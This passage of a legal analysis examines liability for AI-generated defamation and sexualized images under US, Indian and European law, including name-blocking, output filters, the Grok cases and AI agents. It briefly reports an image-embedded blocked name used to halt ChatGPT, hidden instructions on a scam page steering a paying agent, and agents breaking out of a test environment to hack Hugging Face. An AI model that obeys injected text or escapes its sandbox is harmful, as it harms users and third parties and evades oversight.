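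Even when a user supplied the lie, the victim needs that user's name to sue them. An AI provider usually has an account or a log of the conversation, and India's February 2026 Rules already allow for some companies having to identify users to victims. Protecting a provider from liability for falsehoods its users dictate would be much easier to justify if the provider kept those records and a court could order it to disclose them.

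## Can notice and removal work when every output is new?

Notice and removal suits a host because a post stays in one place. If a customer publishes a false review of Larkfield Roofing, the firm can send the site the review's web address, and a moderator can open the same page and delete the review. Somebody can post the lie again, as Zeran learned when new T-shirt advertisements kept appearing on AOL, but a person has to post each new copy.

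A chatbot's accusation isn't posted on a web page that can be taken down. The provider may have a log of the conversation, but deleting it doesn't affect later answers, because the model composes a new one for the next customer who asks. Henderson and colleagues warn that a model may make up something new each time. One answer might say that the attorney general sued Larkfield in 2021, and the next that its owner settled a fraud claim. A model that has produced one such answer may well produce others, since its settings stay the same until the provider changes them.

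Most of these answers are also private. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian, found out what ChatGPT wrote about him only because he asked it. According to *AI hallucinations* (2025), a statement by noyb, the privacy group that took up his case, ChatGPT answered that he had murdered two of his children and tried to murder a third. The answer also correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children, which made the story more believable. Holmen had no way to learn who else had asked ChatGPT about him.

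Ordinary removal works on published copies of an output. Binns found a made-up quotation attributed to him on a clickbait website and suspects that a language model wrote it. He could ask the site to delete the page, but Binns and Edwards point out that even a court order against the site would not stop ChatGPT from producing the words again.

### What a provider can do after a complaint

A provider that wants to stop a falsehood has to change what the system writes in the future. It has seven main ways to do this, and the fastest ones don't change the model itself.

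| Measure | Cost and speed | Main side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Block a name or phrase | Very cheap, almost immediate | Stops true answers too, including those about other people with the name |
| Filter finished answers with a classifier | Cheap per complaint once the company has built it; fast | Stops some harmless answers and delays the rest slightly |
| Correct or exclude retrieved pages | Fast if the provider controls the index, slow if another site must make the correction | Can lose accurate information on the same page |
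| Change the hidden instructions | Cheap and fast | Makes answers about the listed people vague or unhelpful |
| Fine-tune the model | Slower, since it needs examples, training and testing | Can make the model reluctant to discuss people in general |
| Edit the model | Little computing per change, but the company must test for damage | Can alter unrelated answers |
| Make the model "unlearn" training data | Expensive and slow, though cheaper than retraining | Lowers the model's general performance |

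### Blocking names

The crudest method is to block a name outright. In November 2024, ChatGPT users noticed that the name "David Mayer" ended any conversation with an error message. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) attributes this to a hard-coded filter that cut off the model's output before it reached the user. The names Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza had the same effect.

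At least two of these men had a reason to complain. ChatGPT had falsely stated that Hood, an Australian mayor, went to prison for bribery that he had in fact exposed. He threatened to sue, and OpenAI agreed to filter out the false statements within his 28-day deadline. Turley, a law professor, had written publicly that ChatGPT invented a sexual harassment scandal about him and cited a newspaper article that did not exist. He told The New York Times (*Why Wouldn't ChatGPT Say This Dead Professor's Name?*, 2024) that it was chilling for academics to be falsely named and then "effectively erased". Zittrain, also a law professor, said he had never asked OpenAI to exclude him.

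OpenAI said that one of its tools had flagged "David Mayer" by mistake, and lifted the block within days. While the block lasted, it affected everyone with that name. A teacher with a David Mayer in the class could not use ChatGPT to sort the class list. Strangers could also use the block to interrupt ChatGPT. Riley Goodside, an engineer at Scale AI, put the name in faint type in a picture of a math problem, and ChatGPT stopped without telling the user why. A website owner could presumably have kept ChatGPT from reading a page by adding a blocked name to it.

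A name is a poor way to identify a person, whether on a government's list or a chatbot company's. The best-known David Mayer in the story, a theater professor in Manchester, had trouble with banks and travel late in life because a Chechen rebel on a terrorist watch list had used his name as an alias. OpenAI would not say whether its error had anything to do with the professor.

A block may also not cover every product that uses a model. Ars Technica found that the blocked names caused no trouble in OpenAI's API, which other businesses use to build on its models. Hood could have persuaded OpenAI to fix ChatGPT and still found the same accusation in another company's app. For Larkfield, blocking its name would be a bad remedy even if it worked everywhere, because a roofing firm needs chatbots to mention it when homeowners ask for a roofer.

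### Filtering the accusation instead of the name

A better filter looks for the accusation. Volokh sketched one in a 2023 post on The Volokh Conspiracy, *Knowing/Reckless Falsehood Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies*, drawn from his article on libel by language models. The company would write code once to check each finished answer against a table of assertions the system should not produce. It would then add a row for each valid complaint.

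Larkfield's row might record that the firm has faced no fraud lawsuit. A classifier, possibly a second language model, would check every draft answer that mentioned Larkfield for claims that contradicted this. It should block both "the attorney general sued Larkfield" and "Larkfield's owner settled with the state", which a search for fixed words could easily miss, but allow an answer about the firm's prices.

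Volokh accepts that such a filter would block some harmless answers and miss some harmful ones. He is less worried about users who deliberately evade it, because most reputational damage comes from people who simply look up a name, and someone who tricks a chatbot into repeating an accusation will probably know not to trust it. Each entry in the table should also have a review date. If the attorney general does sue Larkfield next year, the filter will hide a true and important fact until somebody updates the table.

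### Correcting sources and instructions

Retrieval sometimes solves the problem without a filter. noyb acknowledges that ChatGPT stopped calling Holmen a murderer after OpenAI let it search the web for information about people. If a falsehood comes from a retrieved page, the provider can exclude that page or wait for the site to correct it.

This doesn't help when the sources are accurate and the model misreports them. James Keene, a former FBI operative whose story became the television series *Black Bird*, is suing Google in federal court in Illinois. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports his allegation that an AI Overview said he was serving a life sentence without parole, "according to Wikipedia". His complaint says the Wikipedia article didn't say this. If so, Google had no page to correct. Binns and Edwards add that a model with retrieval may still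 draw on its original training, and cite research that found fairly high error rates in legal research products that use retrieval.

A provider can also list names in the model's hidden instructions and tell it not to discuss them, or fine-tune it on examples in which it refuses to discuss them. Binns and Edwards doubt that either method is foolproof, and both make the system less useful to people with legitimate questions. Fine-tuning the model to admit ignorance about obscure people and firms seems more promising than training it on individual names, because it would also help those who have not complained.

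### Editing and unlearning

Regulators and claimants often want the company to remove the falsehood from the model itself. Europe's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people a right to have inaccurate personal data corrected or erased. Max Schrems, noyb's founder, asked OpenAI to stop ChatGPT from giving a false date of birth for him. Fortune (2024) reports that OpenAI told him this was impossible. noyb says OpenAI told him it could block data on certain prompts but could not correct it.

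Researchers have corrected facts in smaller models. Binns and Edwards describe work by Kevin Meng and colleagues, who located the layers of a GPT model that produced a particular fact, such as the Eiffel Tower being in Paris. Meng's team then adjusted the weights in those layers so that the model gave a different answer. The model also gave the new answer when the team described the tower without naming it, and a later version of the method could change thousands of facts. The edits can reduce the model's performance on other subjects.

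A fact about the Eiffel Tower is easy to edit because the model gives the same answer every time. But if the model has hardly any information about Larkfield and invents a lawsuit by guessing afresh with each question, there may be no single "fact" to edit, and changing one guess could leave the others in place.

Unlearning is an attempt to undo the influence of chosen training documents without retraining the whole model. One technique, SISA, trains a model in segments and saves its state along the way, so the company can roll back only the segment that used the unwanted data. In a 2024 study that Binns and Edwards summarize, Weijia Shi and colleagues tested several unlearning methods. The methods most effective at removing the material already caused large losses in general performance, but quadrupling the amount to be forgotten lowered performance only slightly further.

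Binns and Edwards expect a model to perform significantly worse if hundreds of thousands of people ask its provider to forget them. Google received about three million "right to be forgotten" requests in its first five years of accepting them. Their estimate of the loss in performance is rough, because researchers usually test whether a model has forgotten a document, and one person may appear in hundreds of documents.

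Unlearning has a more basic weakness against invented accusations because no training document contains them. Making a model forget Lemley's articles, the likely source of ChatGPT's false claim about trade secrets, would erase true information about him. It might also make the model guess more about him, because models guess most about people who rarely appear in their training data. Unlearning is much better suited to a model that has memorized a libelous article or somebody's home address.

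These editing and unlearning studies date from 2020 to 2024 and did not test whether a provider could stop a commercial chatbot from repeating an invented accusation. Companies have replaced their models several times since and may have better methods. For now, a filter on finished answers looks like the most practical response to a single complaint. Retrieval and better training could reduce the number of complaints.

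### How to tell whether a fix worked

A host can confirm a deletion by opening the link, but an AI provider can only estimate how often its model still repeats a falsehood. Suppose people ask a chatbot about Larkfield 1,000 times a month and one answer in 20 falsely accuses the firm of fraud. A filter that stops 90 percent of those 50 accusations still leaves five a month, or one answer in 200.

If the answers are independent of one another, the chance of seeing no accusation in *n* answers is (1 − *p*)^*n*, where *p* is the chance that any one answer contains it. If *p* is 1 in 200, someone who tests the chatbot 20 times has about a 90 percent chance of seeing nothing wrong. They would need to ask about 600 questions to have a 95 percent chance of seeing the accusation at least once. A company could easily automate that test, but a roofer would find it very tedious.

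The same arithmetic shows why the law should not treat every repetition as a failure to act. In this example, the provider has prevented nine in ten accusations, yet it has less than a 1 percent chance of going a month without another accusation. A rule requiring perfect prevention would push it toward blocking the firm's name altogether.

### Volokh's proposal

Volokh would make a provider liable if its system keeps producing a falsehood after the provider has learned of it and failed to take reasonable steps to stop it. He calls this "notice-and-blocking" and compares it with the takedown system in American copyright law. His proposal assumes that Section 230 does not protect the provider, because under *Zeran* a company that has immunity keeps it even after receiving notice.

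Volokh's argument uses the existing libel rule that public figures, such as Starbuck, must prove that the publisher knew a statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true. A company can hardly know in advance that its model will falsely accuse a particular person of a crime. But once that person writes to the company and shows that the articles the model quoted do not exist, someone there knows. If the subject of a story tells a reporter that an accusation is false, and the reporter publishes it without checking, the reporter may be acting recklessly. Volokh thinks the same should apply to a provider that ignores a similar warning.

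He also answers the objection that no employee wrote the accusation. A bookshop's staff don't write the books it sells, but the shop can be liable for a libel once it learns what a book contains. The AI provider has a weaker excuse because it built the system that produces the words.

Volokh would require a company to take only reasonable steps to avoid liability for *knowing* defamation. Even without a specific notice, a private person might still win by proving that the company designed or ran the system negligently, according to a discussion of his article in Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship. If a company claims that filtering is impossible, Volokh would make it prove that. This is sensible because outsiders have little current evidence about what providers can do.

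The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, has proposed a narrower version. The injured person would have to show actual harm and send the exact prompt and output, with an explanation of why the claim is false. The provider would then have a reasonable time to act. An exact prompt would help the provider verify the complaint, but many victims could not supply one. They hear about an answer from a customer or a stranger who did not save it, and the same prompt may produce something else the next day. It would be fairer to accept a description of the accusation and require the provider to search its logs.

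### False complaints and true criticism

A system that acts on complaints will attract dishonest ones. The Volokh Conspiracy concedes that allowing any claims over AI output will lead to many more, "sound or not", and Google's experience with European removal requests suggests that a large share would be invalid. A roofer who defrauded customers could complain that every mention of the fraud was false.

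Volokh responds by separating invented claims from disputed ones. A company would have to act if its chatbot produced a quotation or described an event that appears in no source. If the chatbot accurately reported an accusation from a credible source, the company would not have to investigate who is right. This would protect much true criticism. It would also make the provider's job easier than AOL's would have been, because an AI company can check whether its system had any basis for what it wrote, whereas AOL could not have known whether a user's complaint about a stranger was justified.

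The check can miss a real lawsuit, because a small court may put nothing online. But a provider that can find no source for an accusation had no good reason to make it, and readers lose little if the provider stops making it.

Notice and removal is harder when an answer mixes true and false statements. A plaintiff named Grybniak alleges that Google's AI and xAI's Grok kept misdescribing a settled regulatory case after the companies learned of the errors. Grok had attributed its answer to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American securities regulator, and to a federal court ruling. According to *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits*, the attribution to the Commission seems to be true and the one to the court ruling false. Blocking the whole answer would hide a real regulatory case from investors. The provider should remove the reference to the court ruling and keep the rest, which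 takes a more precise filter than the one that blocked the name "David Mayer".

### When is it the same statement?

Keene's amended complaint shows that much may depend on how a notice describes the falsehood. He says he complained to Google in May 2025, and again after June 27, about Overviews that said he was serving a life sentence. In June 2026, an Overview allegedly said he was serving a life sentence in Butner, North Carolina. The wording was new but the accusation was the same, so a notice about the first statement should clearly cover the second.

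The later Overviews differ more. They allegedly called Keene a "successful drug/gun dealer" in July 2026 and a "former drug-dealing kingpin" in September. Keene denies in his complaint that he ever sold guns or was a kingpin. Google can learn from a notice about a life sentence for murder that its system is unreliable about Keene, but not that these claims are false. Treating that notice as covering everything the system might later get wrong about him would turn Volokh's rule into something close to strict liability to anyone who has complained once.

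A workable test would be whether the new answer accuses the person of the same conduct. "Sued for fraud" and "settled a fraud suit" would count as one accusation against Larkfield, while "employs unlicensed workers" would need a second notice. Several different falsehoods about the same person could still be evidence that the company had done too little to fix the underlying problem. Google had not responded to Keene's amended complaint by mid-October 2026, and none of his allegations has gone to trial.

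### Who has to know?

A company can receive a complaint, classify it, test the model and adjust a filter without any employee reading anything. Bloomberg Government's *Courts Navigating AI Defamation Opens Legal Risks for Companies* points out that algorithms cannot form the state of mind that libel law requires. It suggests that courts may instead consider whether the company was reckless in designing the system or in failing to correct it after notice.

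Under the existing rule for organizations, Starbuck must show knowledge or recklessness in the people responsible for the publication, not just that the information was somewhere in the company. At a newspaper, those people are the reporter and editor. Adams thought that at Google they might be the employees who police the AI's output, and that the legal department might have passed Starbuck's notices on to them.

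That was enough for an early stage of the case, but at trial this rule could reward a badly organized company. If complaints reach only lawyers or software, the staff who could fix the model may never learn of them, and a provider could avoid knowledge by automating its inbox. A better rule would treat the company as knowing about a specific complaint once it has arrived at the company's stated address for complaints and a reasonable time for reading it has passed.

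Warnings from the provider's own checking software should be treated differently. A classifier may flag millions of answers as possibly false, many of them wrongly, and if every flag counted as knowledge, the company would have a reason to switch the classifier off. A flag is much closer to real knowledge if the company has confirmed it or if it matches a complaint the company has already accepted.

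Companies also replace their models often, and it is unclear whether a complaint about one version counts against the next. Starbuck had complained about different statements by Bard in 2023, before Google merged it into Gemini. Adams did not dismiss those complaints as irrelevant, partly because the two products might share a design. A provider can keep its list of blocked accusations when it changes models, so it has little excuse for losing the list.

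### Duties that could replace removal

Since a provider cannot delete the falsehood, the law could require it to prevent the falsehood from recurring. Four duties would largely achieve this.

Before release, the provider would test its system by asking about a sample of ordinary people and small businesses and measuring how often it invents misconduct. After a complaint, the provider would ask several hundred differently worded questions about the complainant, before and after the fix. Testing before release matters most for people who never discover what a chatbot has said about them.

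A complaint channel needs to be open to people who have no account with the company, and a complaint should not fail because it went to the wrong address, as the Munich publishers' first one apparently did. The company should tell the complainant what it changed. Turley said OpenAI never contacted him, although ChatGPT had stopped answering questions about him.

Logs of answers and retrieved pages would let a provider find out whether an accusation came from a source, a user or the model, and how many people received it. The provider could then send those people a correction, which hosts seldom do when they delete a post. Logging also creates a privacy risk, because the logs contain users' questions about their health, families and work. Providers could reduce this risk by keeping logs only for a short period, except for answers that someone has complained about.

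India's three-hour limit for obeying removal orders makes sense for a post that a moderator can delete. If it applied to a model's answers, the provider would have time to do little except block the person's name. Two deadlines would work better for preventing recurrence. The provider would have a few days to filter the specific accusation, and several weeks to find the cause and show by testing that the accusation recurs less often. The first deadline could be shorter for an accusation of a serious crime.

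Binns and Edwards suggest a similarly proportionate approach in data protection law, where the required remedy would depend on how serious the falsehood is and how much the remedy would damage the model. They also want a public duty to take reasonable care against false output, because remedies that depend on individual complaints do little for everyone else. A wrong birth date might justify only a filter. If tests showed that a model regularly invented convictions for private citizens, a regulator could reasonably require the company to retrain it or stop it from answering such questions.

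## Are those who host, embed or repost another company's model protected?

A single answer can involve several companies. Suppose a developer trains a model and uploads it to a site where anyone can download it. The company behind a home-repair app, the deployer, builds the model into its assistant. A homeowner asks the assistant about Larkfield Roofing, reads the invented story about a fraud lawsuit, and posts it on a social network. Larkfield has five possible defendants: the developer, the download site, the app company, the network and the homeowner.

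Section 230(c)(1) protects any "provider or user" of an online service against claims over information from *another* content provider. If the developer's model invented the lawsuit, the developer is probably a content provider and has no immunity. Everyone further down the chain can then point to the developer as the other content provider, so a stronger case against the developer weakens Larkfield's case against them.

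No reported American ruling seems to have decided whether Section 230 protects a model-hosting site, a deployer or a user who reposts a model's answer. The statute's text and older cases allow some predictions.

### Along the chain

The download site has the safest position because it stores a file that the developer supplied, and that file contains numerical settings, not accusations against anyone. The site would lose this advantage if it also ran the model on its own servers and let visitors ask it questions, because it would then be delivering answers, as the app does.

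The social network is immune from liability for the homeowner's post, as it would be for any other post, and under *Zeran* it would remain immune even if Larkfield complained.

The homeowner may be immune too. In *Barrett v. Rosenthal*, the California Supreme Court protected an individual who reposted someone else's article, and copying a chatbot's answer word for word seems similar. This weakens the argument, made by both R Street and Henderson and colleagues, that an injured person can sue a user who spreads a chatbot's falsehood. Larkfield would have a better claim if the homeowner had added "I checked, and it's true", or had asked the assistant to make up something damaging.

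A developer that only releases a model for download has the additional problem that it may not provide an interactive computer service, since the app company runs the server that people use. Larkfield would also have difficulty with its claim against the developer, which never saw the question or sent the answer.

The worst result for Larkfield would be inconsistent rulings in separate cases. One judge might excuse the developer after finding that the user was the author, and another might excuse the user after finding that the developer was the author. Suing everyone in one case would reduce that risk.

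### When a deployer adds something

A deployer that only passes questions to the model and displays the replies has a good textual claim to immunity. Paying for the model should not defeat that claim. In *Blumenthal v. Drudge* (1998), a federal trial judge held AOL immune for a gossip column even though AOL paid the columnist. Larkfield would cite *Accusearch*, but the defendant there had paid for telephone records that were unlawful to obtain, whereas the app company wanted ordinary advice about roofs.

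Most deployers do more than pass messages along. Under the material contribution test, their protection depends on whether their additions helped make the answer unlawful.

A company that embeds another company's model would not lose any Section 230 protection it has by instructing the model to be brief and friendly. It probably would if it told the model to "name local firms with a history of fraud and never sound unsure", because that instruction asks for accusations and suppresses the warning that they might be wrong, which might have made them harmless.

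Similar reasoning applies to documents the app company gives the model. If the company's own file on local roofers wrongly lists Larkfield as a fraudster, the company is the source of the accusation. If the file is accurate and the model misreads it, the falsehood comes from the model.

Fine-tuning is harder to assess because its effects are spread across all the answers. Suppose the original model invents misconduct in one of every 200 answers about small firms, and the version the app company trained on angry customer reviews does so in one of every 20. The tuning would account for about nine in ten of the false claims, although nobody could tell whether it had caused any particular one. A court could reasonably call that a material contribution. Larkfield would need both versions of the model to make this comparison, and the app company may not have kept the original.

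### Hosting a tool and running one's own in India

In *From Neutral Conduits to Content Architects*, the Indian lawyers Anand, Mishra and Dubey distinguish a platform that hosts an AI tool that a third party develops, deploys and operates from a platform that builds its own AI into its service. They think the host can keep its safe harbor until it receives a court order or government notice, and that the outside developer is liable as the originator. A platform that runs its own AI may become a publisher or originator because it chose the training data, the design and the safeguards.

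This distinction is sensible, but it leaves out the home-repair app, whose company did not develop the model but operates the assistant and may write its instructions. The condition in Section 79(2)(b) depends on who selects or modifies the information, not on who owns the software. A deployer that shapes the answers could fail that condition even when it uses another company's model.

Anand and colleagues also describe a much simpler rule from the Securities and Exchange Board of India. Each business it regulates is solely responsible for the AI tools it uses, whether it built or bought them. An investor misled by a broker's chatbot would not have to work out which company caused the error. But the broker would be responsible for faults that only the model's supplier can fix, so it would want a contract that makes the supplier share the cost.

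Indian law differs most from American law in how it treats people who repost. Section 230 protects users, but section 79 protects only intermediaries, who handle content on someone else's behalf, and a person who reposts an accusation on their own account is not doing that.

| Party | Section 230 | Section 79 |
|---|---|---|
| Developer whose model invents the accusation | Probably not immune | Probably unprotected |
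| Site that only stores the model | Probably immune | Probably protected until it receives an order or notice |
| Deployer that only relays answers | Good claim to immunity | Uncertain |
| Deployer whose instructions, documents or tuning produced the accusation | Probably not immune | Probably unprotected |
| Social network that displays the user's post | Immune | Protected while it meets the conditions |
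| User who copies the answer unchanged | Probably immune | Unprotected |

### Grok on X

These distinctions are harder to apply when one corporate group fills several of the roles. xAI makes Grok, and its sister company X runs the social network. Barmann (2026), in *Two States File Lawsuits Against X and SpaceX Over Sexualized Images*, notes that SpaceX now owns both and seems to have renamed xAI as SpaceXSI.

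On December 29, 2025, xAI launched a feature that let people on X select "Edit image with Grok" on any picture posted there. Users asked it to undress real people. PPC Land (2026) reports an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, that Grok produced about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, including 23,338 that appeared to show children. The group examined 20,000 of an estimated 4.6 million images and found 101 that appeared to sexualize minors, so few that the true number could easily be a fifth higher or lower. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, but the estimate is not a minimum or a legal classification.

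Users could obtain and spread the images in three ways, which raise different questions of liability:

- A user makes an image with some other company's software and uploads it to X. X only hosts it.
- A user makes an image in the separate Grok app and keeps it. xAI generates it, and nobody hosts it for the public.
- A user writes to the @grok account on X, which posts the finished image as a public reply. The group both generates and publishes it.

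Hendrix (2026) describes a South Carolina woman who posted a fully clothed photograph of herself on January 2 and found the next day that Grok had publicly posted a version showing her in a revealing bikini. She became the lead plaintiff in a proposed class action against xAI.

Under Section 230, X would be immune from most civil claims over an image that a user uploads, though not from federal criminal charges. xAI has a weak claim to immunity for images that Grok makes. Ashley St. Clair, who sued xAI over images of her, argues that what Grok generates and publishes is "xAI's own creation", according to The Verge (2026).

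X and xAI are separate legal entities, so X might call xAI "another information content provider" and claim immunity for @grok's replies. xAI cannot make that argument. Section 230's wording gives X's argument some support, but X put the editing button beside people's photographs and gave Grok an account to publish from, so a court could find that X helped to develop the images. If common ownership made no difference, any company could protect its network by moving its model into a subsidiary with few assets.

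### What regulators and courts had decided

The Amsterdam District Court dealt with generation and distribution in one case and gave the companies different orders. Offlimits, a Dutch nonprofit that combats online sexual abuse, sued xAI and two X companies. In a letter of March 6, 2026, the companies' lawyers categorically denied that Grok could still make sexual images of real people without consent. On March 9, Offlimits used Grok to make a sexualized video from a real person's photograph. The companies also said that Grok could not produce child sexual abuse material, but admitted at the hearing that they had never tested prompts that mentioned a minor's age, because such a test would be illegal.

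On March 26, the court prohibited xAI from generating or distributing images that undress people living in the Netherlands without their explicit consent, and from producing child sexual abuse material. It also prohibited the X companies from offering Grok on the network while Grok violated the order, although for the American company, X Corp, this covered only the undressing of real people. PPC Land reports fines of €100,000 a day per company, up to €10 million each. The court relied on data protection law for the images of real people and on general tort law for the abuse material. The order is provisional but takes effect immediately.

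The court's order against X shows that a network can offer its users a tool, which is separate from hosting posts or generating images. X itself decides to offer the tool, and a rule about third-party content does not obviously cover that decision.

Britain's regulator, Ofcom (2026), explained in February that the Online Safety Act covers services where users share content with each other, search services and pornography providers. Ofcom could therefore investigate X for letting the images spread, but not the separate Grok service for creating illegal ones. This is almost the reverse of Section 230, which protects the host and leaves the company that generates the image open to liability. According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026), the case against X was still open in October. Ofcom had narrowed it to X's duties on illegal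 content and had made no provisional finding.

The European Commission opened its own investigation in January under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess the risks of their services. The investigation covers the risks of "deploying Grok's functionalities into X" (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Vergnolle found that X's three annual risk reports never mentioned Grok as a risk and argues that a platform should not be able to leave out a system it has built into its service. The argument is persuasive for the @grok account and the editing button, but less so for the separate app. The investigation was still pending in early December.

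On January 2, India's technology ministry threatened X's safe harbor. X admitted oversight failures, removed images and suspended accounts, but the ministry called its reply inadequate and asked about Grok's design, data and filters. X kept its protection, but Supreme Court Observer's *Controversy over Grok’s images* points out that by pressing X directly instead of going to court, the ministry avoided a ruling on whether the safe harbor covers generated images.

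There was no reported Section 230 ruling from American courts in the Grok cases either. Minnesota passed a ban on AI "nudification" in May 2026, and xAI sued to block it days before it took effect. On September 4, Judge Frank refused a preliminary injunction. He thought a company that really feared irreparable harm would not have waited almost three months to sue, according to *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026). Gizmodo reports that he left the "complex" constitutional issues for later. MPR News (2026) reports that xAI gave notice that it would seek Eighth Circuit review.

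On November 23, Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX over the images. Virginia's attorney general, Jay Jones, alleges that the companies removed standard safeguards, advertised a "spicy mode" and falsely told consumers that they were protected from abuse. Section 230 should not bar the claim about false assurances, because the companies made those statements themselves. Barmann reports that Virginia is seeking $2,500 for each willful violation.

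### When the user asked for it

xAI's main answer is that its users are to blame. In January, X announced that anyone prompting Grok for illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploads it, a statement quoted in Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). In London, Jess Asato, a member of Parliament, is suing over sexualized images of her. The company's written defense includes the argument that it "did not determine the content" of users' prompts, according to Claims Journal's *Musk's SpaceXSI Denies Liability in UK Lawmaker's Over Grok Images Suit* (2026). It also argues that the images it left online were so obviously artificial that they could not breach her privacy.

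Prompting Grok differs from uploading a finished image, though, because the user has only an ordinary photograph until Grok adds the sexual content. The images therefore differ from the lie about Larkfield, which a rival typed in full. Asato says the company admits that it rewrote users' requests to add graphic details. If so, Grok contributed more than the users asked for.

xAI could compare Grok to photo-editing software, whose maker is not the author of what people draw with it. The comparison would be good for a tool that carries out each stroke, but Grok works out the whole picture from a short request.

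The user is still responsible too, just as someone who commissions a forged painting shares the guilt with the forger who painted it. Courts can put most of the fault on the user and still treat the provider as a creator of the image. The provider's share of the fault should be small if the user worked hard to defeat reasonable safeguards, and much larger if a plain request was enough or the company had advertised what the tool would do.

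xAI has tried to shift the cost by contract. In July 2026 it sued a South Carolina man who, it alleges, used Grok to make child sexual abuse material. Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, writes that this is understood to be the first suit by an AI company against a user over its own system's output. xAI says he engineered his prompts to get around its safeguards. It wants him to cover the cost of lawsuits by his alleged victims, because its terms of service require users to indemnify it.

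Such a clause can move money between xAI and the user, but it doesn't bind the victims, and a user facing prison is unlikely to be able to pay. xAI also told the court that in 2026 it had suspended 52,222 accounts and made 73,604 reports to the American clearinghouse for missing and exploited children, leading to at least 244 arrests. These efforts are substantial, but they come after someone has tried to make an image, and often after the system has made it.

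Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok's CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (2026) describes another suit, in which a woman alleges that her stepfather chose Grok because it was less restrictive than other models and used it to make more than 7,000 abusive images from a childhood photograph of her. She also alleges that xAI reported only the original photograph and did not respond when investigators asked for the generated images and his IP address. If that is true, xAI withheld the evidence needed to pursue the user, even though it wants courts to do so.

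A provider may not need immunity when the person suing is also the user who prompted the statement. If Larkfield's owner coaxed a chatbot into calling the firm fraudulent and then sued over that answer, the provider could reply that the firm had invited the statement and that nobody else had read it.

### Agents that act

An AI agent can act as well as write. Suppose a homeowner tells one to hire Larkfield and pay the $8,000 deposit, and it sends the money to an impostor with a similar name. The homeowner would claim that the provider's system handled the payment carelessly. Section 230(c)(1) fits that claim poorly, because the claim does not treat the provider as the "publisher or speaker" of anything.

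Immunity should depend on what the provider would have had to do differently. If the agent posts a false review of Larkfield, the provider would have had to check or withhold words, which is a publisher's job, but if the agent pays the wrong company, the provider would have had to check the recipient. The provider could argue that a payment is only information sent between computers, but so is nearly everything a business does online, and on that view the immunity would cover a bank's mistaken transfers.

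The case is harder if a scammer's web page contains hidden instructions that trick the agent into paying, because the harmful text then comes from a third party. Even so, the homeowner is suing because the agent obeyed the text, not because the provider displayed it.

The Ninth Circuit considered an agent's conduct in *Amazon v. Perplexity* on August 4, 2026. Perplexity, an AI company, offers a browser with an assistant that can shop for users. Amazon told Perplexity to keep the assistant off its site, but Perplexity continued and avoided Amazon's block by not identifying the assistant. Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal hacking law, and won a preliminary injunction.

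The Ninth Circuit rejected the injunction. The hacking law punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorization, and the court held that the assistant "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". Techdirt reads the opinion to mean that the user who gave the instruction, not Perplexity, accessed Amazon.

The ruling does not interpret Section 230, but its reasoning would make it harder for a provider to argue that its agent is a separate content provider. If an agent writes a false review on its own initiative, the author has to be the user, the company or both.

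The ruling also works best when a user has asked for the act in question. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Anthropic then reported similar incidents. No customer had given those agents a task, so the only people involved worked for the developers. Techdirt reports a general view that the hacking law probably does not apply, since it requires intent and no human decided to break in. The owner of a damaged system could still sue for negligence, and the developer could hardly argue that it had only published someone else's information.

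Indian law would probably give agents even less protection. Section 79 covers third-party information, and a mistaken payment does not fall into that category. An agent that decides for itself when and to whom to send a message also initiates the transmission and selects its receiver, so its provider could fail two conditions that an ordinary chatbot usually meets.

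## What must an injured person prove when there is no immunity?

A company that loses its immunity can still win the lawsuit, because the claimant must prove everything the law would require against a newspaper or a carmaker. Prodigy lost its main defense in *Stratton Oakmont* but never paid anything, and the *Bouck* investors got past Section 230 but lost under securities law. Moen (2026), in *ai chatbot lawsuits*, a survey of court records published by an app company, found that no court had held a chatbot company liable for a death or an injury by October 25, 2026. That is partly because the suits are new and the best-known one settled.

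| Claim | What the claimant must prove | Hardest part when a model wrote the words |
|---|---|---|
| Defamation | A false statement of fact about the claimant, publication to someone else, fault and usually damage | Fault, and finding out who read the statement |
| Negligence | A duty of care, careless conduct, causation and injury | What a careful AI company would have done |
| Design defect | An unsafe product design, causation and injury | Separating the design from the words |
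| Failure to warn | A danger the company knew or should have known about, a poor warning, causation and injury | Whether a better warning would have changed anything |
| Deceptive practices | A misleading claim to consumers about the product | Whether the claim was specific enough to mislead |

Larkfield Roofing would have to rely mainly on defamation. Negligence and product liability generally compensate people for injuries and damaged property, and courts rarely let a business use them to recover lost sales alone.

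### Defamation when nobody meant the words

Courts judge a statement by how a reasonable reader would understand it, regardless of what the writer meant, so a sentence can be a statement of fact even if no human wrote it. "In 2021 the state attorney general sued Larkfield Roofing" is a statement of fact by that standard. The provider can still argue that, given its warnings about errors, a reasonable reader would not take the sentence as fact.

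Publication requires only one reader besides the claimant. If Larkfield's owner finds the accusation by typing in the firm's name, nobody else may have seen it, and the owner needs a homeowner who is willing to testify to having seen it too. The provider's logs might identify hundreds of readers, but a claimant normally gets access to them only after surviving a motion to dismiss.

Fault is harder to prove. A public figure has to prove "actual malice", meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. A private person or an ordinary local firm usually has to prove only negligence. Since a model has no state of mind that the law recognizes, the claimant has to prove that the people who built and ran it were at fault. None of them saw the sentence about Larkfield before the homeowner did, so Larkfield would have to show, for example, that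 they tested the system carelessly or ignored a complaint.

Damage is often the hardest element for a business to document, because most people who read something bad about a roofer call another one without explaining why. Wolf River, however, says it has customers who canceled contracts and gave the reason.

### *Walters v. OpenAI*

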